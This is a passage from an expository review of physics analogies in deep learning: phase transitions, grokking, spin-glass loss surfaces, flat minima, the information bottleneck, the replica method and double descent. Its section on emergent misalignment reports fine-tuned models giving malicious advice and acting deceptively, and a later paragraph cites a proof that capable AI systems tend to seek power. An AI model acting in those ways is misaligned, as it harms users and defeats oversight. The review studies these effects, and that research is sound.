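*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several smooth measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. This is a good answer to Schaeffer's objection about scoring, but it doesn't settle whether the change sharpens with size.

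Theorists have got further with grokking. Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel argued in 2023 that it is a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps and two phases can exist side by side, as ice and water do at 0°C. They analysed two-layer networks in which each neuron's weights either stay random or line up with the rule behind the answers. After grokking, the network is a mixture of both kinds of neuron. Their theory has an order parameter and a limit of large size, so they use "phase transition" in its full sense.

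A first-order transition can also be slow to start, as when very pure water stays liquid well below freezing until a crystal happens to form. This might help explain the long delay in grokking. But the theory describes the state that noisy training eventually settles into, not the gradual path that Nanda and colleagues observed.

### Emergent misalignment

The most worrying claim of a transition concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrow task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated subjects. Models trained on secure code didn't, nor did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

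Edward Turner and colleagues soon reported a sharp transition during this kind of training, in a version with very few adjustable weights. Also in 2025, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch looked for order parameters. They described candidates in plain English, such as how aligned or how wordy an answer is, had a language model score answers on each one, and measured how much of the total change in the answers each captured. Behaviour changed later in training than a peak in the size of the gradients had suggested. The method is useful for finding out what changed, but unlike the magnetization of a large magnet, a score for wordiness isn't zero in one phase.

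Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated Turner's experiment by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, and the model became misaligned. To locate a transition, they measured how sharply the weights changed direction at each training step. This measure spiked at step 200 in the first round of bad advice, but didn't spike when they retrained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again. Such signs of a transition didn't consistently match the model's behaviour.

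The recovery had also looked abrupt, since 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Their scoring could also make a small change look like a jump. A coherent answer counts as misaligned if another model rates its alignment below 30 out of 100, so a drop from 32 to 28 is counted the same way as a drop from 90 to 10.

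Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. Larger models were more susceptible, so a developer who tested the training data only on a small model might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

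### Similar networks and shared exponents

Physicists also have a precise test for universality, which is whether different systems share the same exponents near their critical points. Simon and colleagues use the word more loosely, for behaviour that recurs across many kinds of network. For example, image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues also compare this to convergent evolution, in which different species find similar solutions to similar problems, and that comparison fits better than the one with physics.

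The boldest claim of this kind is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from text and another from images. To test this, researchers give pictures to an image model and the matching captions to a language model, then check whether pictures with similar representations in the image model have captions with similar representations in the language model.

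Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the result depends on how researchers measure similarity. One popular measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs and runs from 0 to 1. Unrelated models ought to score 0, but wide ones overlap by chance. If each model represents *n* inputs with *d* random numbers apiece, the score is roughly

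r/(1 + r), where r = d/n

In Gröger's comparison of real models, *r* ranged from 0.19 to 8. Random numbers would score 0.16 and 0.89 at those ratios. Depth inflates the score further, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores can rise even if their representations are no more similar.

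Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counting only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between centered kernel alignment and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. A measure based only on each input's ten nearest neighbours, where chance agreement is about 1%, kept a correlation of about 0.85. Better models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but not at increasingly similar distances. The team calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis.

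Part of the Platonic hypothesis therefore survives, but it isn't universality in the physicist's sense. A magnet and a liquid share an exponent even though they are made of different things. An image model and a language model may have similar nearest neighbours simply because the pictures and captions show the same world, and Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the similarity comes from the data. Scaling laws are closer to the physics. Hestness and colleagues found that improving a network's design left the exponents unchanged, as expected if the design is an irrelevant detail. But the exponents varied between tasks, so networks as a whole don't form one universality class.

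### Forecasting from smaller models

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute, that his work meant people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities in larger models. If a jump comes from the scoring, developers can forecast it. In the 20-token example, they can extrapolate per-token accuracy from small models at 0.80 and 0.85, then raise the result to the 20th power to predict the share of perfect answers. They should still make that last calculation, because an attack on a computer system may fail unless every step is right, and in that case the strict score is the one that measures the danger.

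A real phase transition would be much harder to forecast. A large magnet has no magnetization at any temperature above its critical temperature, so its magnetization doesn't show how close it is to the transition. Small models below a threshold would be just as uninformative, and researchers would need another warning sign. Fluctuations grow near a continuous transition, so susceptibilities like the ones Timaeus measures might help, but a first-order transition may give little warning.

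*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump comes from the scoring, from a sharp limit that finite models approach, or from a new mechanism inside the network. Zhao's experiments add chance as another possible cause. If one small model in ten learns a skill, there is a 59% chance that none of five training runs will produce a model that learns it, and few developers could afford to train their largest model even five times.

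Du's loss thresholds allow a partial forecast of a model's abilities. Developers can predict the next model's loss quite accurately, so they can tell when it will pass a threshold that earlier models have already crossed. They can't use the same method to find abilities whose thresholds no model has reached yet.

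## Physics analogies that failed or were overclaimed

Borrowing a whole argument from physics is riskier than using a word like "emergence" loosely. Readers can still check the graph that the word describes, but anyone who borrows the argument also takes on its conclusion. Four such arguments drew wide attention between 2013 and 2017 and were later challenged.

### The loss surface as a spin glass

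Large networks trained from different random starting points usually perform about equally well, even though gradient descent could get stuck in a bad local minimum. A network's loss has a huge number of these minima, where every small change to the weights increases the loss. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) proposed an explanation based on spin glasses, materials in which interactions between atoms randomly favor either aligned or opposite spins. Mathematicians had proved that in a large model of this kind, nearly all local minima have almost the same energy. With three-way couplings, the shallowest typical minima are still about 98.5% as deep as the deepest. If a network's loss has the same shape, almost any local minimum is good enough.

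The argument starts from a correct formula. The output of a network with ReLU neurons is a sum over all paths from the inputs to the output. Each path contributes its input times every weight along the way, or nothing if a neuron on the path is off. A spin glass's energy is also a sum of products, with random couplings in place of the inputs. To make the two match, Choromanska and colleagues assumed that:

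- every path has its own random input, independent of all the others;
- every path is on or off at random, with the same probability, whatever the input;
- a small set of distinct weights, repeated throughout the network, could do the same job;
- these weights appear about equally often everywhere;
- the squares of the weights add up to a fixed total.

The first assumption is far from true. In their own experiments, the images had 100 pixels and the largest network had 500 hidden neurons, so there were 50,000 paths to each output. The theory treats the inputs to these paths as 50,000 independent random numbers, but there are only 100 pixel values. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) pointed out that the correct answers also drop out of the theory's final formula, so the loss is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn.

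Choromanska and colleagues called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and offered an experiment in support. They trained networks with 25 to 500 hidden neurons on shrunken images of digits, 1,000 times from random starting points. The final losses bunched closer together as the networks grew, as they did in simulated spin glasses. This result fits the theory, but it would also fit almost any other explanation of why large networks are reliable.

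*Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi et al., 2018) put the analogy to a harder test by comparing training with the sudden cooling of a spin glass. Gérard Ben Arous and Yann LeCun worked on both this paper and the original. Both systems slow down as they run into more and more flat directions. But the glass gets stuck well above its lowest energy and keeps slowing down as it ages, while the networks reached a loss near zero and then drifted around at the bottom. One network did behave like a glass when the team cut its hidden neurons from 10,000 to 10. The analogy therefore worked for a network too small for its task, but the theorem is about very large networks.

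The strongest version of the claim, that bad local minima don't exist, also failed. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) proved that they exist under mild assumptions, though not that training often finds them. Some researchers kept extending the analogy. For example, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues removed the restriction to ReLU neurons in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020). But according to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), researchers in more recent work no longer try to derive a network from a spin glass, and instead use spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent.

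Spin glass theory itself has done very well on problems that really are random. One such problem is to find values for yes-or-no variables that satisfy a long list of random conditions, each involving three of the variables. The theory predicts that solutions disappear above about 4.267 conditions per variable. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) describes an algorithm, based on the theory, that solved problems with 100,000 variables at up to about 4.2 conditions per variable.

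Zecchina and Perrupato report a second limit, below the storage limit, for the neuron that memorizes random answers with weights of +1 or −1. With 1,000 weights, the storage limit is about 830 answers, but the dense clusters of solutions that algorithms find start to break apart at about 770. Learning is conjectured to become hard at that point, even though solutions still exist.

### Training noise as temperature

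Another argument borrowed from physics was meant to explain why trained networks do well on new data. It treats the noise from training on random batches as heat, with a temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. A warm system spends more time in a wide, flat valley than in a narrow one because the wide valley contains more states. A flat solution also tolerates small errors in the weights, which supporters took as the reason it generalizes.

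However, the jitter is uneven and tends to be strongest where the loss is steepest, so it isn't thermal. Huang and Deng describe two consequences. The weights can keep circulating after the loss has settled, whereas in thermal equilibrium every movement is as common as its reverse. The time to escape a valley also follows a different law. If a barrier is ten times the temperature, halving the temperature makes a thermal escape take about 22,000 times as long. In one calculation for training noise, the escape time depends on a power of the learning rate instead of an exponential.

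Training could still favour flat valleys. Huang and Deng argue that uneven noise favours them even more than thermal noise would, because it perturbs the weights most in sharp valleys. The definition of "flat" is a more serious problem.

If a ReLU neuron with incoming weight *a* and outgoing weight *b* should output 1 for an input of 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², and the steepest curvature at any perfect solution is a² + b². This curvature is 2 when a = b = 1 and about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, but the neuron computes the same function in both cases, so it must generalize equally well. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that rescaling can make the curvature of a ReLU network's minimum arbitrarily large. They also considered measuring flatness by the volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss, but by that measure every minimum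 is infinitely flat.

So curvature alone can't explain generalization. Huang and Deng think local entropy, which counts the good solutions near a given one, resolves the ambiguity. It does for weights of +1 or −1, which can't be rescaled. For ordinary weights, "near" still depends on the scale, so the ambiguity remains unless the researcher fixes the scale in a principled way.

Training can also find flatter regions without any noise. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used the whole dataset at every step, which amounts to a temperature of zero. They found that the curvature climbed to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and hovered there. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, the curvature rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. At a learning rate of 0.16, the 2/η threshold is only 12.5, yet the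 network still trained successfully in 329 steps. With a learning rate low enough to stay below the threshold throughout, it would have needed at least 16,622 steps. Cohen and colleagues didn't claim that the curvature was related to generalization.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explained what holds the curvature down. Above the threshold, the weights bounce from one wall of a valley to the other. If they are a distance *x* from the valley floor and the curvature is *S*, the bouncing adds ½Sx² to the loss. Gradient descent lowers this part of the loss too, by moving along the valley to where *S* is smaller. The average push is

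−½⟨x²⟩∇S

where ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared distance and ∇S is the direction in which the curvature rises fastest. If the curvature is too high, the bouncing grows and the push gets stronger. Once the curvature falls below 2/η, the bouncing dies down.

Averaging over the bounces gives a smooth equation, called the central flow, which accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks over long stretches of training. The usual noise equations can't do this because, without noise, they reduce to a smooth descent with no bouncing.

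The central flow describes only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, and it doesn't explain why the curvature rises in the first place. Training on small batches typically keeps the curvature even lower, so noise does matter, and Huang and Deng count this in favour of the flat-minima view. That view also led to sharpness-aware minimization, a practical training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The better account of the curvature resembles the mechanics of fast oscillations rather than the physics of heat.

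### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, who had trained as a physicist, proposed with two colleagues in 1999 that a good summary of an input keeps what helps predict the answer and discards the rest. They called this the information bottleneck. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that deep networks learn such summaries in two phases. In their account, a network first fits its training data quickly, then spends most of its training compressing, meaning that its hidden layers lose information about the input. They argued that this compression explains why networks generalize.

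They used a physics analogy to explain the compression. Once the loss is low, they argued, random batches make the weights diffuse like particles in a liquid. They claimed that this diffusion increases entropy and makes the hidden layers lose information the task doesn't need.

Their evidence came mainly from a small network whose neurons used the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To measure information, they divided that range into 30 bins and recorded which bin each output fell into. An example with one neuron shows how the bins can mislead. The neuron receives four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, and its weight grows, as weights usually do in training.

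| Weight | Tanh outputs | Information | ReLU outputs | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 1 bit | 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | −0.76, −0.46, 0.46, 0.76 | 2 bits | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 bits |
| 5 | −1.00, −1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1 bit | 0, 0, 5, 10 | 1.5 bits |

The tanh neuron's four outputs always differ slightly, so without bins the information is 2 bits throughout. Binning the outputs makes the neuron appear to learn and then compress. The ReLU neuron shows no compression with bins of the same width.

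Andrew Saxe and colleagues found the same pattern in whole networks in 2018. Tanh networks compressed and ReLU networks generally didn't, though both could generalize. Compression also appeared when they trained on the whole dataset at every step, so random batches weren't the cause. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe's team had estimated the information badly. Later studies with other estimators found compression in some ReLU networks, but not consistently.

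The claim that a universal compression phase causes generalization failed. In 2019 Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues added noise inside the network, which makes the information well defined, and concluded that the binned measurements had mostly been tracking clustering, in which a network's representations of inputs from the same class move closer together during training. The clustering is real, and researchers can measure it directly. They also still use the information bottleneck as a training objective, by adding a penalty on the information a layer keeps.

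### Intelligence as an entropic force

The boldest of the four claims concerned intelligence itself. In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist, and Cameron Freer, a mathematician, proposed in *Physical Review Letters* that intelligent behaviour might come from a tendency to keep as many futures open as possible. They wrote this as a force:

F = T∇S

Here *S* is the entropy of all the paths the system could follow over a set period, and *T* sets the strength of the force. In two of their simulations, a particle moved to the middle of a box and a cart balanced a pole upright. In two others, disks solved puzzles that the authors compared to tool use and social cooperation.

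For example, suppose a particle on a row of five cells must move one cell left or right at each step and can't leave the row. It has two possible two-step paths from an end cell, three from the next cell, and four from the middle. If all paths are equally likely, the entropy is highest in the middle, so the force points there.

Ordinary entropic forces, such as the pull of a stretched rubber band, are real. The band's molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, and random jostling is enough to produce the pull. But nothing in physics pushes a particle towards places with more possible futures. Somebody has to calculate those futures and then apply the force, as the simulations did, so the program already contains the planning that the theory was meant to explain.

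The same year, the physicist Bert Kappen objected that if time moves in steps and the random noise is the same in every state, the entropy of the paths is the same everywhere and the force is zero. In the row of cells, removing the ends gives every position four paths, and the force disappears. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *The New Yorker* that a few toy simulations were no basis for a general theory of intelligence. Intelligent people also often close off options, for example by finishing a job or keeping a promise.

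The theory of causal entropic forces, which holds that intelligent behavior arises from a force that keeps future options open, has produced the fewest results of these analogies as an account of intelligence. Keeping options open is sensible advice for a planner with no particular goal, and computer scientists had already proposed a similar measure, called empowerment, in 2005. Alexander Turner and colleagues later gave AI safety a more careful version, which involves no force and treats options as useful for reaching a goal. They proved in 2021 that in many simple environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps options open, which is one reason to expect capable AI systems to seek power.

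### Shared faults and a defence

Each argument relied on an assumption that held in the physical system but not in the neural network. Couplings in a model spin glass are independent, and thermal noise is uniform. Choromanska and colleagues at least listed their assumptions, while the effect of Tishby's binning went unnoticed until someone changed the type of neuron. The same can happen without an analogy, as when Kaplan's team left out the output layer because the curves lined up without it.

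The evidence was also weak, because results such as losses bunching together or a pole staying upright could hardly have counted against the theory. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to make predictions that experiments can check and to be explicit about where it stops working. The central flow meets both standards, because it predicts a whole curve and is explicit about which kind of training it covers.

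Physics terms sometimes named a phenomenon without explaining it. Calling jitter a temperature helps only if the equations for heat then give the right answers, and calling a planning program a force adds nothing. The term "emergent ability" had a similar problem. Mehta and Schwab's mapping included an exact equation, but it couldn't explain learning because it also held for untrained networks.

Wrong models often lead to right ones, and that is the best defence of these papers. In 1824 Sadi Carnot treated heat as a fluid, which it isn't, and still found the limit on the efficiency of engines that physicists use today. The spin-glass paper gave Baity-Jesi's team something definite to test, and the argument about flat minima led people to measure curvature during training. This is a good reason to publish speculative analogies, though not to believe them before anyone has tested them. Some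 of the decisive tests were also easy to run. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby could have tried ReLU neurons, and anyone who thought noise kept the curvature low could have trained a network without noise.

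## Disagreements between physicists and machine learning researchers over method and credit

Physicists and machine learning researchers still disagree about how much proof a theory needs, and sometimes about who deserves credit for it. A strict mathematician would have rejected most of the physicists' analogies at the first false assumption, along with the replica method, which has given physicists many correct results about learning through steps that nobody could justify.

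### The replica method

Every arrangement of a magnet contributes e^(−E/T) to a total that physicists call Z, and the free energy is −T ln Z. The couplings in a spin glass are random, so theorists want the average of ln Z over all the couplings that might have occurred. That average is very hard to calculate. The average of Zⁿ is much easier when *n* is a whole number, because Zⁿ describes *n* copies of the system, or replicas, with the same couplings. An identity connects the two:

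average of ln Z = limit of (average of Zⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to 0

Suppose Z is equally likely to be 1 or 100, so the average of ln Z is 2.30. The right-hand side is 49.5 at n = 1, 2.92 at n = 0.1 and 2.36 at n = 0.01, so it moves toward 2.30 as n shrinks.

In the replica trick, physicists calculate the average only for whole numbers *n* = 1, 2, 3, …, then put *n* = 0 into the resulting formula. But values at whole numbers don't determine a formula. For example, sin(π*n*) is zero at every whole number, so adding it would leave the calculated values unchanged but add π to the answer. Shinzato (2016), in *Validation of the Replica Trick for Simple Models*, tested this step on several simple models and found it valid. Physicists also let the system become infinitely large before *n* goes to 0, although the identity requires the opposite order. And they have to guess how similar the replicas are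 to one another.

The first attempt, by David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick in 1975, applied the replica method to a spin glass in which every pair of spins has its own random coupling. They wrongly assumed that all pairs of replicas were equally similar, which gives an entropy of about −0.16 per spin at absolute zero. That is impossible, because the entropy is the logarithm of a number of arrangements and can't be negative. According to *Spin Glasses and the Parisi Formula*, Sherrington and Kirkpatrick recognized in their original paper that the answer had to be wrong at low temperatures.

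Giorgio Parisi read about the failure in a library at the end of 1978. In his *Nobel Lecture* (2023), he recalls dividing the *n* replicas into 2*n* groups of half a replica each. He then repeated the subdivision infinitely many times, which replaced the single number for the replicas' similarity with a function. The new answer had no negative entropy. In Scientific American's *Mathematician Who Tamed Randomness Wins Abel Prize*, the mathematician Michel Talagrand says Parisi took steps that "mathematicians would consider as sorcery".

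Parisi's formula was nonetheless right. According to the Abel Prize (2024) citation, Francesco Guerra proved that it bounds the free energy on one side, and Talagrand proved the bound on the other. Chatterjee (2026), in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, treats Talagrand's proof, published in 2006, as the central event in making the subject rigorous. But Parisi (2009), in *The mean field theory of spin glasses*, pointed out that the mathematicians used his answer as a guide and reached it with quite different tools. Their proof confirms the formula but does not justify the use of a fractional number of replicas.

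Mathematicians have since proved several replica predictions about learning. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) covers a broad class of models with one layer of weights. *Asymptotic Errors for Teacher-Student Convex Generalized Linear Models* (2020) proves a formula that the physicist Yoshiyuki Kabashima had conjectured for training on a convex loss, which has no bad local minima. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025) extends this kind of result to non-convex losses, which can have bad local minima, but only where all the replicas are equally similar. Jian Ding and Nike Sun proved in 2018 that a neuron with *N* weights, each +1 or −1, can store at least about 0.83*N* random answers, and Brice Huang proved in 2024 that it can store no more. Both proofs assume a property of an explicit function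 that so far rests on numerical evidence.

*Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) says that mathematicians and computer scientists have often not taken physicists' results seriously. This claim is anecdotal, although publication dates show that some results waited a long time for a proof. Parisi's formula, for example, was published in 1979 and proved in 2003. Charbonneau (2022), in *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique*, describes an oral history project on the tension between efficacy and rigour, which may eventually provide better evidence about attitudes.

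The 2021 work also says that such proofs add no essential understanding and only bring a wider audience. This understates their value, because a proof shows when the method is used properly. The method's first answer was wrong, and physicists noticed because it gave a negative entropy, which is absurd. But a wrong prediction of a network's error might look reasonable. *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) recommends learning both approaches, since the physicists' methods give the right answer with much less work if "properly used".

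### Guarantees and typical cases

Theorists also disagree about what is worth proving. Classical learning theorists look for guarantees that hold for any data distribution, while physicists calculate what usually happens for a specified one.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a simple guarantee. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives every possible trained network a weight P, with higher weights for simpler networks. After training on *n* examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

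error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

One choice is to set P to about 2^(−n), where n is the number of bits in the network's compressed file. If a network classifies 50,000 training images without a mistake and compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, then with 95% confidence its error on new images is at most 24%. Real networks are much harder to compress, but Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% for one with millions of weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

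The guarantee holds for any source of images, but it limits only the average error over new images from the same source as the training images. An attacker can still pick images from the 16.6% that the network may get wrong. Ruling out rare failures this way also takes a very large number of examples. A sharper bound for networks with no training errors removes the square root and the 2, but the 1,000-byte network would still need about 5.5 billion examples to guarantee fewer than one error in a million.

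A physicist's average-case calculation predicts typical error rather than setting a limit on it. *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* describes such a theory for lazy networks, which is accurate but requires a compute-intensive analysis of the kernel on the full dataset. In a safety argument, a developer could use the prediction to estimate how much more data would bring the typical error down, then test it. Guaranteeing anything about a particular model requires a proven limit, which is usually too weak to be reassuring. Neither approach gives the bound on dangerous behaviour over every input that Greenspan and colleagues would like.

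### The alchemy dispute

Many machine learning researchers see little value in either kind of theory. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy, a collection of tricks that work but that hardly anyone understands.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers built telescopes before anyone had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also said the demand for theory had led the field to neglect neural networks for more than ten years, because nobody could guarantee that their training would converge. He compared using only the methods that theorists understand to looking for lost keys under a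 street light after dropping them somewhere else.

LeCun explained the neglect from his own recollection as a participant and gave no data. Engineering often does come first, as he said, but steam boilers exploded for decades while engineers learned how to build them, which makes this a poor precedent for anyone worried about safety. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) discusses the same comparison and whether being the new alchemy would be so bad. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), by a teacher of cryptography, compares the alchemy Rahimi described to the state of cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a theory.

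The critics wanted better experiments as well as more theory. Rahimi suggested removing parts of a system one at a time to see what each does, much as Porian's team later changed Kaplan's set-up one step at a time. Recht recommended the toy problems that physicists use.

Zdeborová (2020), in *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists*, made the fullest case for bringing in physicists. She thought learning theorists insisted on complete rigour while engineers only wanted to reduce test error. Few people were running experiments purely to understand networks, or explaining the results with sound arguments that fell short of proof, and physicists are used to doing both. She also argued that a theory has to deal with a network's design, its training algorithm and the structure of its data together. For example, learning even a simple network can be computationally intractable on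 the worst possible data, so something about real data must make it easier.

She admitted that physicists' early work had not met this standard, because it assumed unstructured data and networks with at most two layers, and did not solve training by gradient descent. Her case is an opinion, and the only evidence she offers of physicists' growing involvement is a list of recent workshops, reviews and journal issues. The work she describes also doesn't require a physics degree. Jeremy Cohen's experiments on curvature are a good example of it, and he did them as a doctoral student in machine learning.

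### Double descent

Zdeborová also wrote that classical learning theory couldn't explain how deep networks behave. A standard example is double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its test error falls, rises to a peak where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, and then falls again.

A model with one weight, trained on one example, shows why the peak occurs. If the input is 0.01 and the training answer is off by 0.1, the weight has to be off by 10 to fit it. If the example instead has 100 input values of about size 1, a model with 100 weights can fit the same answer in infinitely many ways. The fit with the smallest weights spreads the error over all of them, so each is off by only about 0.001.

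In linear regression with random inputs, the error climbs steeply as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, then falls as more parameters are added. Beyond the peak, with *n* examples, *p* parameters and noise of variance σ², the noise adds an error of σ²n/(p − n − 1) if the method chooses the smallest weights that fit the examples. With 101 examples, this added error is 101σ² at 103 parameters, about σ² at 202, and 0.1σ² at 1,100.

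Double descent had been observed decades before it became famous in 2019, when Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named it and speculated about why nobody had noticed it earlier. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when F. Vallet and colleagues saw it in experiments with artificial data. Manfred Opper and colleagues derived it mathematically in 1990 for an infinitely large model. These physicists varied the number of examples relative to the number of parameters, so their curves pass through the peak in the opposite direction to Belkin's. In 2000 the pattern recognition researcher Robert Duin varied the number of features on real data and got curves much like Belkin's.

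Belkin's team added to the physicists' earlier work by also finding double descent in two-layer networks and in random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues then found it in modern translation networks and in image classifiers trained with some wrong labels (*Deep Double Descent*, 2019). *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* credits the physicists with seeing the effect first and Belkin's line of work with recognizing what it meant for modern machine learning, which seems fair.

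Publication dates establish that physicists described double descent first. The evidence that machine learning researchers overlooked them is anecdotal, because Loog and colleagues give dates but no citation counts. One example is *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, a post on an AI alignment forum, which said that Belkin's team discovered the effect. Another is *Double Descent* (Trefethen, 2026), which fitted polynomials to 51 points on a smooth step. The largest error exceeded ten million at degree 50, where the polynomial first passes through every point, and fell at higher degrees. Trefethen dated the first half of this error curve to 1901 and the methods behind the second half to the 1970s, and asked whether anyone had put the two together before 2019. Vallet and Opper had already done so for linear classifiers.

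Their papers appeared in physics journals, which probably limited how far the knowledge spread. But Wilson's list of early papers on the effect also includes a 1991 paper by LeCun and others, so a leading machine learning researcher knew about the effect and the knowledge still didn't spread.

Wilson thinks those disputing credit also overlook that learning theory could explain double descent all along. He agrees with Zdeborová that some classical measures fail because they penalize a model for being able to fit random noise. Guarantees like the one above avoid this problem because they depend on the simplicity of the solution that training finds, and in the second descent larger models can be easier to compress. The general approach dates from the 1980s and 1990s. If Wilson is right, physicists who said that learning theory had failed were judging it by its best-known branch.

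Physicists have also reached some results after researchers in other fields had. Gardner's 1987 figure for a neuron's storage limit matched one that the engineer Thomas Cover had published in 1965. Like Belkin, she went further than her predecessor, because her method also handles correlated patterns and restricted weights. The theory of intelligence as an entropic force came eight years after empowerment, a similar idea from computer science. In these cases too, the claims to priority are based on publication dates. Similar complaints about priority followed the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

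### Physics or biology

Interpretability researchers have a friendlier disagreement about which science to copy. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who pioneered the study of circuits, wrote in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) that physics encourages people to zoom out, while biology encourages them to look closely at a network's internal structure. He compared his own work to the first dissections, and a neuron with several unrelated functions to a gene with several unrelated effects. Biologists simplify gene networks by looking for small, recurring patterns of connections, and he reported that one such pattern made some circuits in image networks up to 50 times simpler.

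Olah called his note on analogies between biology and deep learning rough and biased towards work he had been part of. He expected most of these analogies to be weaker than the ones from physics, and he couldn't find a good biological match for features that split into finer ones in larger models. Greenspan's roadmap later compared this splitting to a change of resolution, an idea from physics. Olah, the best-known advocate of the biological approach, also used physics when he later co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, which includes a phase diagram.

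*Interpretability through two lenses*, a post from August 2025, argues for a physics approach to interpretability alongside the biological one. Its author thinks the search for features and circuits produces useful findings but keeps adding complexity, with millions of features to interpret and far more ways to combine them. A physicist would look for a few general laws, ideally something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models, though the author admits that such laws might be less directly useful than circuits. Part of the post's evidence was the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Gröger's corrections have since weakened.

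A commenter objected that averaging misses rare failures such as a one-sentence jailbreak, a common objection in AI safety, and added that a large-scale variable is valuable only if someone can steer it easily and predictably. The author replied that the second law of thermodynamics was only an example of a general guide, just as knowing that perpetual motion is impossible guides engineers. That is a reasonable defence of physics as a source of understanding, but the commenter was asking for a way to prevent harm.

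In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call interpretability a "strange science" because it uses the methods of natural science to study human-made mathematical objects. They point out that mechanistic interpretability depends on an unproved conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn; using methods from physics instead of biology doesn't remove that dependence.

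Vaintrob defends another habit of physicists, working with theories they know to be flawed. In *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, he objects to the view that ideas are either right or useless. His example is the old quantum theory, which physicists used from 1900 to 1925. It allowed some electron orbits and forbade others for no good reason, and everyone admitted that it made no sense. Werner Heisenberg still built a better theory out of its tables of numbers. Vaintrob thinks interpretability can make progress in the same way, and that in some respects it is already past the stage of the old quantum theory.

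Commenters replied that physics is unusually easy because physicists can get almost unlimited data to check their theories against. Vaintrob answered that this is even more true of neural networks. Another commenter argued that physicists can combine explanations of small parts into an explanation of the whole, whereas neuroscientists understand single neurons well but not groups of them. This objection is more serious because interpretability has the same difficulty.

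Physicists could also test the old quantum theory against very good measurements. It gave the correct wavelength for hydrogen's red line, 656 nanometres, but failed on helium, so they knew where it needed replacing. Interpretability researchers can test an explanation of how a network does clock arithmetic almost as strictly, but they have no comparable measurement for deception.

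## The 2024 Nobel Prize and the dispute over whether AI is physics

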